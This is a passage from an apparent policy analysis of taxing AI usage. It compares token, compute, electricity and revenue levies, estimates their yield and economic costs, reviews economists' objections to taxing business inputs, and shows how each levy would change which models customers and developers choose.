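| Half the operations, half the price | $2,500 | $5,000 | $2,500 |

If the seller keeps the whole saving, the percentage tax behaves like the fixed one. If competition forces the seller to pass it all on and computing accounts for the whole price, the percentage tax falls as far as the FLOP tax. Most cases will lie between these two. For example, if computing makes up half the price and the seller passes on the full saving, the price and the tax both fall by a quarter. Bain found that token costs halved in a single year, which suggests that the fall can be steep.

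So the F/2 argument supports a fixed tax per token, which would bring back the problems with tokenizers and languages that a percentage tax avoids.

Even a specific token tax is stable only if a given job keeps taking the same number of tokens. Figures compiled by the investor Tunguz show that this number can change quickly. Claude Opus 4.5 used 76% fewer tokens than Sonnet to reach the same outcome, and Gemini 3 used 74% fewer than Gemini 2.5. Claude Opus 4.7, which had a new tokenizer, used 47% more tokens than its predecessor. Although Opus 4.5 costs 67% more per token than Sonnet, a job that cost $1 on Sonnet cost only 40 cents on Opus because it used fewer tokens. Moving that job to Opus would cut a specific token tax by 76% and a percentage tax by 60%. The comparisons cover particular tasks and may not hold for others, but the swings are as large as the one in the F/2 example.

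Token use is also less closely tied to displaced work than the example suggests. If a developer charges $500 for a website, the first customers to use a model instead may well be replacing a developer. Once a website costs 5 cents, people will order sites they would never have paid a developer to build, and the tokens used to build those sites don't displace anyone's work.

A tax on computing work falls when a model becomes more efficient. Whether that is a defect depends on the aim of the tax. A government that wants to replace lost payroll tax has reason to dislike it, but if the aim is to make AI companies pay for the energy they use, the tax is working roughly as it should.

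### Chip-hours and electricity

Chip-hours are easier to observe than FLOPs because compute providers already rent out chips by the hour. But an hour on a new chip can do several times the work of an hour on an old one. Unless officials convert every chip to a common standard, a company can lower its tax by buying newer hardware. A company can also process more customers' requests at once on each chip, which reduces the chip time per request.

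The chips that run AI models can also run weather forecasts or render films. One U.S. Senate bill groups AI training and inference with blockchain validation as "high-density compute". A tax on such a category would be simple to apply but would reach well beyond AI. To tax AI alone, officials would need to know what each customer was running, but compute providers have good commercial reasons not to inspect this too closely.

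Separating inference from training is harder still. Irwin and colleagues report that cloud companies already record whether a job is inference or pretraining, the long first stage of training. Later stages are harder to classify, because developers often have a model generate many answers, grade them and adjust the model accordingly. Generating those answers uses the chips in much the same way as serving a customer. If only inference were taxable, a developer would classify those hours as training. Taxing all chip-hours would avoid disputes over classification, but it would also tax building models as well as using them.

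Electricity raises the same problem of separating AI from other uses. Utilities already meter electricity, but Faivre and Cen think it would be much harder to decide which part is AI-related. They give the example of a search engine, whose results indirectly generate data that companies use to train AI models.

A tax on only the electricity used for AI must also specify how to count power for shared equipment such as cooling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data centre draws 100 megawatts around the clock, of which AI chips use 50, other servers 30, and cooling and other overheads 20. The AI chips use 438 million kilowatt-hours a year, or 547.5 million with a proportional share of the overheads. At 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, including that share adds about $1.1 million a year to the tax. Salinas's electricity bill would not require this calculation because it would tax all the electricity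 a large data centre uses, including the power for streaming films.

Legislators could also tax the capacity that a data centre reserves instead of the electricity it uses. Faivre and Cen explain that a tax on use encourages companies to save power, while a tax on reserved capacity encourages steadier and more predictable demand. Predictability matters to utilities because they build for the demand they expect, and other customers may have to cover the cost if it does not appear. A similar utility charge in Ohio already requires large data centres to pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. A tax on reserved capacity would be a poor way to tax AI use, because a company would owe the same whether its chips were busy or idle.

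### Revenue

A tax on revenue avoids most of these measurement problems, because the tax office doesn't need to define a token or compare chips. Prices also already differ by type of use. Anthropic's rate card, for example, lists different prices for different service tiers and context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once). A tax set as a percentage of revenue therefore collects more from the more expensive uses.

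Price is a reasonable measure of what a service is worth to the customer at the margin, but it also reflects competition, discounts and the seller's strategy. A free chatbot funded by advertising might have no AI revenue, so officials would have to decide whether its advertising income counts.

They would also have to define what counts as an AI business. Sanders's bill applies to companies with more than $200 million in gross receipts from "AI trades or businesses", which, Thomson Reuters reports, include data centres, computing infrastructure, AI services and advanced robotics. Such a broad definition makes it harder for companies to avoid the tax by relabelling receipts, but it also extends the tax to activities that have little to do with running models.

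Discounts matter if a law taxes the market value of tokens instead of actual receipts, as one half of H.R. 10044 does. Claude Sonnet 5 had a list price of $3 per million input tokens and an introductory price of $2. Under Anthropic's rate card, promotional prices do not change list prices. A 2% tax would be 6 cents per million input tokens if market value means the list price, and 4 cents if it means the promotional price.

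### Taxing the higher of two measures

Since a seller can shrink any single measure, legislators could use two and charge whichever gives the larger tax, as H.R. 10044 does. Sellers then gain nothing by lowering one measure further once the other gives the larger tax.

This gives less protection if a single change can lower both measures. In the next table, each tax starts at $5,000, and the last column shows the higher of the specific token tax and the 10% tax on receipts.

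| What the seller does | Fixed sum per token | FLOP tax | 10% of receipts | Higher of token and receipts taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts two tokens as one and doubles the price | $2,500 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Halves the operations and the price | $5,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 | $5,000 |
| Attributes half its receipts to other software | $5,000 | $5,000 | $2,500 | $5,000 |
| Redefines tokens and also reattributes receipts | $2,500 | $5,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 |

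Under the combined rule, none of the first three changes reduces the tax. In the last row, the seller lowers both measures at once, and only the FLOP tax still raises the full amount.

H.R. 10044 gives less protection than the last column suggests because both of its measures are in dollars. If the market price of tokens halves and use stays the same, both halve. Casar's earlier measures, token counts paired with computing power, would not have fallen with prices.

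Irwin and colleagues also welcome a combination of token and FLOP taxes. Adding the two taxes together would be easier for companies to manipulate than charging only the higher one. If a company owes $2,500 under each tax, halving its token or FLOP count saves it $1,250, a quarter of its total bill. If each tax were $5,000 and the company paid only the higher one, halving one count would save nothing.

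This protection requires every company to keep, and every auditor to check, two sets of figures, even though only one determines the tax due. Legislators also have to keep the two rates in balance. The two levies in the first section started out equal, but once prices fell, a rule that took the higher amount would have applied only the specific levy.

Taking the higher of two uncertain figures also makes honest companies pay too much on average. Suppose a company should owe $100, but each measure is independently off by $10, with equal chances of being too high or too low. The higher figure is $110 three times out of four, so the company pays $105 on average. A third measure with the same errors would raise the average to $107.50. Legislators could lower the rates to compensate, but companies with unusually uncertain figures, such as those that sell AI mainly in bundles, would still pay more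 than others.

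## Revenue, who bears the cost and the argument against taxing business inputs

The best public sales figures for estimating what a levy would raise come from two companies. Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which projects its latest sales over a full year, was about $81 billion on 31 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). On the combined $131 billion, a 3% levy would raise $3.9 billion a year and a 10% levy $13.1 billion, if customers did not react.

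### What a levy would raise

The true base could be larger, because these figures leave out Google and every other seller, or smaller, because they include foreign sales that an American levy might not reach. Recent quarterly sales were also lower than the run rates suggest. In the third quarter Anthropic took in $16.95 billion, most of it from token use, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). OpenAI took in $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Four quarters of these combined sales would come to $107.8 billion.

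Accounting choices also change the tax base. Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* that OpenAI's annualised revenue figure fell from about $70 billion to $50 billion, partly because of a different accounting treatment. Companies also seem to differ on whether they count sales through cloud companies gross or net, according to Peterson (2026) in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Amazon sells $100 of access to Claude and keeps $20. Anthropic could record either $100 or $80, so a tax on receipts would need a rule about which amount to use.

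Future sales could be far larger. Peterson calculates the annual sales OpenAI and Anthropic would need in ten years to justify investors' 2026 valuations of $852 billion and $965 billion. If investors discount future cash at 15% a year and a quarter of revenue eventually becomes free cash flow, the two companies together need sales of $2.79 trillion a year. With a 10% discount rate and a 40% free cash flow margin, they need $733 billion. Neither figure is a forecast, since the investors may be wrong.

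Payroll tax revenue is the natural comparison because supporters want the levy to replace taxes on wages. The economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, put payroll taxes at about 36% of federal tax revenue. That is about $1.8 trillion of the roughly $5 trillion collected each year.

| Annual sales taxed | 3% levy | 10% levy | 10% levy as share of today's payroll tax |
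|---|---|---|---|
| $107.8 billion (third quarter of 2026, times four) | $3.2 billion | $10.8 billion | 0.6% |
| $131 billion (latest run rates) | $3.9 billion | $13.1 billion | 0.7% |
| $733 billion (year ten, easier assumptions) | $22 billion | $73 billion | 4.1% |
| $2.79 trillion (year ten, harder assumptions) | $84 billion | $279 billion | 15.5% |

A specific levy needs a token count, and American companies do not publish a full one. China's reported volume of 140 trillion tokens a day gives a sense of scale:

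140 trillion × 365 ÷ 1 million × $0.50 ≈ $25.6 billion a year.

That yield assumes nobody changes their behaviour, and at this rate they probably would. If Chinese customers now paid an average of 50 cents per million tokens (an invented price), the levy would double what they pay. If they then used half as many tokens, the levy would raise $12.8 billion.

Cuban estimates that his tax would raise $10 billion a year. At his maximum rate of 50 cents per million tokens, that would require 55 trillion tokens a day, about two fifths of the Chinese volume. The estimate is plausible because it is close to what a 10% levy on OpenAI and Anthropic would raise, and 50 cents is 10% of the $5 per million tokens that the firm in the first section pays on average.

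All these sums are small beside the federal budget. In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Michel (2026) considers a much wider base, an optimistic projection of $1.4 trillion in AI spending next year. Michel notes that even a 100% tax on that spending would not cover the current federal deficit, but this is a strange test, because hardly any single tax would pass it. A 10% tax on the same base would raise a useful $140 billion, though it would probably fall mostly on chips and buildings and much less on the use of models.

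### Could it replace the payroll tax on a lost job?

When AI replaces a worker, a levy on the AI can raise less than the payroll tax lost, a shortfall the totals don't show. Employers and workers together pay 15.3% of most wages in payroll tax, or $9,180 a year on a $60,000 salary. The employer's half brings the cost of the worker to $64,590, not counting benefits, so a firm that wants to save money will switch to AI only if the AI costs less than that, levy included. A 10% levy on the AI bill could then raise at most $5,872, and a 3% levy at most $1,881. If the AI cost a tenth as much as the worker, levy included, the 10% levy would raise under $600.

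So none of the proposed percentages would replace the payroll tax lost when AI displaces workers, and the shortfall grows as AI gets cheaper. The levy would have to raise the difference from uses of AI that displace no one. Other taxes would narrow the gap, since the firm's savings would become either higher profits, taxable at 21%, or lower prices for its customers.

An ad valorem levy yields less per token as AI gets cheaper. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. A 10% levy would have raised $6 per million tokens at a price of $60 per million in 2020, and one cent per million at a price of 10 cents in 2026.

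Revenue per token need not fall that far, because buyers keep moving to better models. In data from OpenRouter, the economists Demirer, Fradkin, Tadelis and Peng found that the average price paid per token stayed roughly constant, according to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), which rechecks their results. Meanwhile, the price of a given level of capability fell roughly a thousandfold, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. A government could therefore collect steady revenue per token but lose almost all its revenue from a particular kind of work. If the tokens for a job once cost $10,000 and now cost $10, the revenue from a 10% levy falls from $1,000 to $1, while the payroll tax on a person doing the same job would be unchanged.

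### Who pays, and what the economy loses

In a competitive market, a simple formula gives the pass-through of a levy. If *D* is the percentage by which buyers cut their use when the price rises by 1%, and *S* is the percentage by which sellers expand supply, then for a small tax

pass-through = *S* / (*S* + *D*).

In the short run *S* may be low, because a company that has already paid for its chips has a strong reason to keep using them even at a lower price. Peterson cites a Reuters count of at least $518 billion in infrastructure obligations at Anthropic, about 80% of which the company cannot cancel or must pay for regardless of use. With *S* at 0.2 and *D* at 1, buyers bear a sixth of the levy. Over several years *S* may be higher, because sellers can build fewer data centres. With *S* at 5 and *D* still at 1, buyers bear five sixths.

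Nobody really knows what *D* is for AI as a whole. The best-known estimate, by Demirer, Fradkin, Tadelis and Peng, is just above one, according to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*. At that value, a 10% rise in price goes with a fall in use of slightly more than 10%. But the economists compared companies that host the same open-weight model at different prices. A customer can switch from an expensive host to a cheaper one without using less AI, whereas a levy would raise the price at every host. The response to a general levy should therefore be weaker, at least at first.

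*State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter traffic, also describes overall demand as inelastic, meaning that use falls by a smaller percentage than the price rises. It finds large differences between users. Companies with critical tasks pay high prices, while hobbyists and developers' automated pipelines mostly use cheaper models. It also finds signs that very cheap models led people to use them for far more tasks, which suggests that the long-run response to price is larger.

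The evidence on how price affects token use is weak. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) tests whether developers use fewer tokens per request when their supplier charges more. In two versions of the statistical test, tokens fall by 0.11% to 0.12% for each 1% rise in price, and in a third they rise by 0.19%. The effect of price is hard to isolate because developers send their more complex work to more capable models, so price and difficulty move together. Among coding agents, tokens per request rose from 41,000 to 118,000 between March and October 2026 while the price fell relative to quality, but better models could account for much of that growth at any price.

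A levy also stops some use altogether. Suppose a report costs $10 of computing to produce and is worth $10.50 to a customer. At a price of $10 the customer buys it, and at $11 with tax the customer does not. The government collects nothing and 50 cents of value disappears, which economists call a deadweight loss. If *B* is annual sales, *t* the tax rate and *p* the pass-through, then approximately

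fall in use = *p* × *D* × *t*

deadweight loss = ½ × *p* × *D* × *t*² × *B*.

The next table uses $131 billion of sales and assumes complete pass-through.

| Rate | *D* | Fall in use | Revenue | Deadweight loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.3 | 0.9% | $3.9 billion | $18 million |
| 3% | 1 | 3% | $3.8 billion | $59 million |
| 10% | 0.3 | 3% | $12.7 billion | $197 million |
| 10% | 1 | 10% | $11.8 billion | $655 million |

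The economic loss from a tax grows with the square of its rate. Critics use this to argue that a tax on a market as small as AI would need ruinous rates to raise substantial revenue. The same formula also supports modest levies, because at 3% the loss is at most about 1.5 cents for every dollar raised.

But this calculation assumes that competition has pushed prices down to the cost of supply. If 30 cents of every dollar of sales were margin above running costs (again an invented figure), each dollar of lost sales would also cost the economy 30 cents. In the bottom row of the table, $13.1 billion of sales disappear, so the additional loss would be $3.9 billion, six times the original loss. The losses in the table are therefore probably too low for the leading models, which have few close rivals.

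### Why economists object to taxing inputs

Businesses buy much of the AI that these companies sell and use it to produce other goods and services. In 1971 Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved that, under certain conditions, the best tax system never taxes what firms buy from one another. All its revenue comes from taxes on wages and other household income or on final consumption.

Suppose a law firm can review a contract with either $95 of tokens or $100 of a lawyer's time. Without a tax, it uses the tokens. A 10% levy raises their cost to $104.50, so the firm uses the lawyer. The levy then raises nothing from this contract, and the review takes $100 of resources instead of $95. A tax on the finished review, at the same rate for either method, would raise revenue while the firm kept using the tokens.

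The general proof works the same way. When the government removes a tax on inputs, firms produce more from the same labour and equipment. The government then adjusts its taxes on wages and finished goods so that households face the same prices and pay as before. Households are no worse off, and the government can give them the extra output, so the original tax system can't have been the best one available.

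For this to work, four things have to be true:

1. The government can set taxes on wages and finished goods at whatever rates it likes. Otherwise it could not keep households' prices and pay the same.
2. Firms compete, and their owners keep no untaxed profits beyond the normal return on their investment. Otherwise removing the tax would change the owners' incomes too.
3. Prices reflect every cost and benefit of production. Otherwise the cheapest method for the firm may be an expensive one for everyone else.
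4. The tax office can tell a purchase by a business from a purchase by a consumer.

Brian Albrecht relies on the result in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Economic Forces, 2026) and calls a compute tax "about as bad as a tax can be". He mainly opposes a tax on chips and data centres, which he expects to raise the cost of everything from drug discovery to fraud detection. He also argues that a tax on capital that can easily move abroad ends up reducing wages, because it leaves workers with less equipment. He considers whether the right rate is negative, meaning a subsidy, since people learn from one another's use of a new technology, but he distrusts such arguments, whether they favour a subsidy or a tax.

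Michel repeats much of this for Cato and stresses that a tax on inputs "pyramids" through later products. A firm that does everything in-house pays less tax than a chain of firms that sell to one another to make the same product.

The levy would pyramid more the more times it applied along the supply chain. Albrecht compares pyramiding to a 10% tariff on car parts that compounds into an effective 30% tax on the car. A levy that applies once cannot raise a final price that much. If tokens make up 20% of a product's cost, a 10% levy adds 2% to that cost. The levy compounds only if several companies in the chain owe it. H.R. 10044 covers both firms that develop large models and firms that sell access to them. Suppose a developer sells $100 of tokens to a reseller, which adds $20 of its own costs, and each company owes 3% and passes it on. The developer owes $3. The reseller's price before its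 own tax is then $123, on which it owes $3.69. Together they owe $6.69, or 5.6% of the untaxed price of $120, which is nearly twice the bill's 3% rate.

In *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, Muresianu of the Tax Foundation argues more from history than from theory. He asks readers to imagine a nineteenth-century tax designed to slow the railways, and points to American tariffs on capital goods in the 1890s, which slowed investment and growth. He also cites Federal Reserve research that partly attributes Europe's slower growth since 2000 to weaker investment in new technology. These examples suggest that discouraging a useful technology can slow growth, but they do not show that a 3% charge would discourage AI use very much.

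The theorem is about raising a given amount of money with the least waste, so it doesn't refute someone who wants less automation for its own sake. Albrecht concedes that a compute tax would slow automation, and Casar considers that an advantage.

### Korinek and Lockwood: tax the consumer, spare the investment

Anton Korinek, who holds an unpaid seat on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, and Lee Lockwood accept the theorem and ask what it would permit. Their longer paper, *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), divides the future into two stages. In the first, AI displaces much human labour, but people are still the consumers. In the second, autonomous AI systems own capital and reinvest most of what they produce.

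In the first stage, taxes on wages raise less because there are fewer wages to tax, and consumption taxes become the main source of revenue. A 25% consumption tax takes 20 cents of every dollar people spend, whether the dollar came from wages or from wealth they already had, so it reaches the owners of AI companies when they spend. A token tax on consumers is one such tax, and Korinek and Lockwood accept it. They reject a compute tax for this stage, except as a fallback if consumption taxes prove hard to collect, and compare it to a tax on steel during the industrial revolution.

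Muresianu lists them among economists who want special taxes on AI, but they accept only a limited token tax, which would exempt all sales to businesses. They also say that governments today should tax most consumer goods at the same rate, which argues against singling out chatbots. In their view, special rates become more attractive only as wages shrink and governments need other revenue. One practical reason they give for such rates is that digital services are easier to monitor than goods sold on a black market.

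In the second stage, consumption taxes also fail, because a machine that reinvests everything buys nothing that a sales tax covers. Korinek and Lockwood compare its capital to a growing tree, which will yield less later if the government harvests too much now. In their simplest model, the best annual tax rate on this capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4%. A compute tax could then become a main source of revenue. Anyone who expects this stage soon has a reason to set up the system for collecting such a tax early, but not to start charging it yet.

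### Does the tax system already favour machines?

The economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the effective tax rate in the United States is around 25% on labour and closer to 5% on equipment and software. Their estimates quantify the tax gap behind the old argument for a robot tax.

In the contract example, suppose the lawyer would do the review for $93 and taxes on wages add $7. The law firm would use the tokens for $95 rather than pay $100 for the lawyer, even though the lawyer's time costs society only $93. A 10% levy on tokens would reverse the decision, this time for the better. Cutting the tax on the lawyer's wages would do the same, and would also correct the choice between the lawyer and every other kind of machine. The theorem still holds if the government can set taxes on wages as it likes, but the argument for a levy rests on the premise that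 it can't. If Congress will not give up part of the $1.8 trillion in payroll tax, a levy on the competing machine may be the best correction left.

Albrecht, who cites Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford on the same imbalance, would rather have Congress fix the asymmetry directly.

Michel and Muresianu deny that there is much asymmetry to fix. Firms deduct wages from their taxable profits in the year they pay them, and since 2025 they can do the same with the cost of most equipment. Michel thinks the 5% estimate comes largely from misreading the effect of such early deductions, which postpone tax. He puts the top federal rate at about 40% for both wages and corporate profits paid out to shareholders. He accepts one significant difference, the employer's share of payroll tax, but argues that it mostly comes out of workers' pay and so does not make them more expensive to hire.

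A firm that buys tokens deducts the cost at once, just as it deducts wages. The disputed figures on equipment therefore affect the law firm's decision only through the price the AI company charges, and the main tax difference between tokens and wages is payroll tax. The employer's share is 7.65% of most wages. A token levy of about the same rate, which is between Amodei's 3% and Weinberg's 10%, would roughly match it. But if Michel is right that workers bear the tax through lower pay, the matching levy should be smaller. His argument is weakest for workers near the minimum wage, because employers can't lower their pay to offset the tax.

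Korinek's work with the economist Joseph Stiglitz provides another exception to the advice he gives with Lockwood. It found that if redistributing income is costly, a government should discourage technology that replaces workers and encourage technology that makes them more productive. Korinek and Lockwood say that similar reasoning applies to token taxes. This exception also rejects the assumption that the government can freely adjust its other taxes. It would justify a levy only during the transition, because steering technology towards helping workers stops being effective once their labour has lost most of its value.

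### Layoffs, lost customers and market power

Falk and Tsoukalas dispute the premise that prices reflect every cost. As Faivre and Cen summarise their argument, when a firm lays off workers, other firms lose sales because people without wages buy less. The firm does not count those lost sales when it decides to automate, so it automates too much. A tax on automation could correct this.

In an invented example, replacing a worker with AI saves a firm $3,000 a year, and the worker then spends $30,000 a year less. If the shops and landlords who lose that business made 20 cents of profit on each dollar, they lose $6,000 in profit, twice what the firm gained. But the firm now pays an AI company, whose staff and suppliers also spend money. The worker may also find another job, and a central bank can lower interest rates to support spending. The argument is therefore strongest when many people lose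 their jobs at once and the gains go to people who save most of what they receive.

Even then, a usage levy would be an imprecise remedy. A hospital that uses AI to read more scans without laying anyone off would pay the same as a call centre that lays off everyone. A charge on layoffs would target the harm much more directly. Other harms from AI could also make the premise about prices false, but they depend on what people do with a model and little on who paid for it.

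The competition premise is doubtful too. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports that a standard index of market concentration fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, roughly equivalent to going from two equal firms to five. But *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* finds that concentration among model developers rose by 72% when measured by dollars spent on OpenRouter instead of tokens. Where a few companies earn profits far above what they need to stay in business, Korinek and Lockwood would tax those profits heavily, since doing so discourages nothing useful.

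A usage levy is a poor way to tax excess profits because it takes no account of profit. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company returned to an operating loss in that quarter. A 3% levy on its sales would still have come to about $510 million. A finance ministry would welcome that revenue, but an economist who wants to tax only excess profits would object to collecting it from a company making a loss.

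### Exempting business customers

Korinek and Lockwood's exemption would satisfy the theorem but greatly reduce revenue. Business customers' share of OpenAI's revenue passed half in the third quarter, according to Blake, so consumers account for less than $25 billion of its $50 billion run rate. Anthropic sells mostly metered tokens, and its consumer share is probably lower. If that share were a fifth, the two companies' taxable sales would be about $41 billion. A 3% levy would then raise $1.2 billion instead of $3.9 billion, and a 10% levy would raise $4.1 billion instead of $13.1 billion.

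The exemption would also cover most work by agents, which businesses buy to write code, answer customers or process documents. Blake names coding agents among the products behind OpenAI's growth in business sales. A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe would still bear the levy, while a bank that replaces a department with AI would not. As agents use more tokens, the taxed share of all AI use would probably shrink.

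Albrecht says that with the exemption the proposal is just a sales tax or value added tax on consumer AI services, and that nobody should call it a compute tax. He is right about how the government would collect it. But the tax would be much narrower than a general sales tax and would create its own distortion. Suppose a man spends $20 on tokens to draft his will and pays a 10% levy of $2. His neighbour pays a law firm $200 for a will that the firm drafts with the same $20 of tokens. The firm is exempt, so the neighbour pays no levy. A general consumption tax at the same rate would charge the neighbour $20.

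A value added tax deals with this by taxing every sale and refunding businesses the tax on what they buy. At 10%, a law firm that buys $100 of tokens pays $10 of tax on them. It then charges its clients $100 of tax on $1,000 of advice, subtracts the $10, and sends the government $90. The clients bear the full tax, and the tax does not affect the firm's choice between a lawyer and a model. Muresianu recommends such a tax for the United States, the only developed country without one. It would raise far more than a token tax because it covers nearly everything people buy. But it would not offset the payroll tax on human work, because it taxes advice the same whether a lawyer or a model produces it.

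Even a simple exemption depends on the theorem's last premise, that someone can decide who is a business, and this is hard to do for AI subscriptions. A freelance translator may use one account for clients in the morning and for holiday plans in the evening. Sellers could ask for a business registration number, as they do in countries with a value added tax, but they can't easily check what each question was for. With a 10% levy on a $20 subscription, falsely claiming the exemption saves $2 a month, so few people would bother, but more would if the rate were high enough to replace much of the payroll tax.

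Casar's bill takes almost the opposite approach. It would tax open-weight models only when a company uses them to reduce workforce costs, so its tax on these models would fall only on business inputs. Korinek and Lockwood would exempt these uses because they want the levy to raise money without making production more expensive. Casar wants the levy to make up for the payroll tax that employers stop paying, and exempting employers would leave very little to tax.

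## How a levy changes which models people use

A customer facing a usage levy can buy less AI or switch to a model that incurs less tax for the same job. The unit taxed determines which model that is. A fixed sum per token favours models that finish a job in few tokens, and a compute tax favours models that do few operations per job. A tax set as a percentage of the bill does not change the models' relative prices.

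### A large model and a small one

Suppose a large model does a task in 2,000 tokens, which cost 4 cents at $20 per million. A small model reasons at greater length and needs 10,000 tokens, which cost 3 cents at $3 per million. The large model has 200 billion active parameters (those used for any one token), and the small model has 20 billion. At about two operations per active parameter per token, the task takes 800 trillion operations on the large model and 400 trillion on the small one.

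| Cost of the task | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| No levy | 4.00 cents | 3.00 cents |
| 50 cents per million tokens | 4.10 cents | 3.50 cents |
| $1.25 per million tokens | 4.25 cents | 4.25 cents |
| 10% of the bill | 4.40 cents | 3.30 cents |
| 1 cent per thousand trillion operations | 4.80 cents | 3.40 cents |

The specific token tax falls five times as heavily on the small model. At a rate of $1.25 per million tokens, the two models cost the same, and at any higher rate the large one is cheaper. The compute tax falls twice as heavily on the large model, which widens its cost disadvantage.

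The 10% levy keeps the price ratio at four to three, but it is not perfectly neutral, because the price gap grows from 1 cent to 1.1 cents. A customer willing to pay up to 1.05 cents more for the large model's better answers would buy it without the levy but switch to the small model with it.

For any two models, let *P* be the higher price per token, *p* the lower price and *t* a specific levy. The cheaper model costs less per task as long as it uses fewer than

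(*P* + *t*) / (*p* + *t*)

times as many tokens as the dearer one. In the example this limit is 6.7 without a levy and exactly 5 at $1.25. As the levy rises the limit falls towards 1, where the model that uses fewer tokens always wins, whatever its price.

### The same calculation at current prices

List prices now differ far more than $20 and $3. OpenAI charges 80 times as much for output from GPT-6.2 Astra, its flagship, as for output from GPT-6 Luna, so Luna can use up to 80 times as many output tokens as Astra before it costs more. A specific levy of 50 cents would cut that to about 40 times as many.

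Customers pay for input too. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, calculates an average price per token for a model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by assuming that 70% of tokens are cached input, 20% fresh input and 10% output. The next table applies that mix to five current models. The GPT-6.2 prices come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and those for Muse Ember, Meta's smallest model, from its *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). The other prices come from Anthropic's and OpenAI's price lists.

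| Model | Fresh input | Cached input | Output | Average price | 50-cent levy as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 | $5.88 | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | $5.74 | 9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $1.47 | 34% |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.077 | 649% |
| Muse Ember | $0.10 | $0.004 | $0.50 | $0.073 | 687% |

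Cuban's ceiling of 50 cents would raise the price of the most capable models by less than a tenth but multiply the price of the cheapest by more than seven. Even a levy of 2.5 cents would raise the price of Luna by about a third.

The levy probably wouldn't often push customers up to frontier models, because the cheaper models cost so much less to begin with. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026) compares two models that scored one point apart on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.72 per task and GPT-6 Astra cost $3.26. If both used the standard mix of tokens, Sol needed about 490,000 tokens per task and Astra about 423,000. A levy of 50 cents per million tokens, Cuban's ceiling, would add 24 cents to Sol's cost and 21 cents to Astra's, and Sol would still cost less than a third as much. The two would cost the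 same only if the levy were about $38 per million tokens, 76 times that ceiling.

The levy would matter more where a cheap model competes with an even cheaper alternative, such as ordinary software or not doing the task at all. Muse Ember averages 14 cents per task on the Index. On the standard mix, 14 cents buys about 1.9 million tokens, and the levy on those tokens would be 96 cents. That would raise the price of a task to $1.10, and many jobs that are worth doing with AI at 14 cents would no longer be worth doing.

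A model's size and price per token are also poor guides to what a job costs. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash cost more to run through the Index than Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger model. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which had the same score and the same list prices for input and output. Fable used 78,000 output tokens per task, while Astra used 27,000, so a fixed levy per output token would be 2.9 times as high per task for Fable. Some of that difference may come from the Claude tokenizer, which splits English text into more tokens than rival tokenizers do.

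Nobody outside the companies can do the same calculation for a compute tax on these models, because OpenAI does not disclose how many parameters GPT-6 Astra has. Developers of open-weight models publish the figure. Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B, on a list from Artificial Analysis, has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active. Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 26B A4B* describes a Google model with 26 billion parameters, of which 4 billion are active. A compute tax would charge about 24 times as much for a token from Qwen as for one from Gemma, or 92 times as much if officials counted all the parameters, so a law would have to specify active ones.

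### What developers would build

A levy can also change which models developers train. To learn from a token, a model first processes it in a forward pass, which takes about 2 operations per parameter. The training software then works backwards through the network to adjust the parameters, and this backward pass costs roughly twice as much as the forward one, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025). Training therefore takes about 6 operations per parameter per token. For a model with *N* active parameters that trains on *D* tokens and later serves *T* tokens to users,

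lifetime computing ≈ 6*ND* + 2*NT*.

A developer can often reach the same quality with a smaller model by training it on more data. This increases the computing used for training and reduces the computing used for inference, so a compute tax on inference alone makes the smaller model more attractive.

Suppose a developer expects to serve 11 trillion tokens and has two designs of equal quality. One has 100 billion parameters and trains on 2 trillion tokens, and the other has 50 billion parameters and trains on 8 trillion tokens. The figures below are in trillions of trillions of operations, and the last row counts each taxed operation as 1.2 operations.

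| | 100 billion parameters | 50 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1.20 | 2.40 |
| Serving users | 2.20 | 1.10 |
| Total | 3.40 | 3.50 |
| Total with a 20% tax on serving | 3.84 | 3.72 |

The tax on inference leads the developer to build the smaller model instead of the larger one. Computing for inference halves, but computing for training doubles, and total computing rises by 3%. So a government that taxed inference to save electricity could slightly increase computing instead. If the tax also covered training at the same rate, the larger model would remain the cheaper choice.

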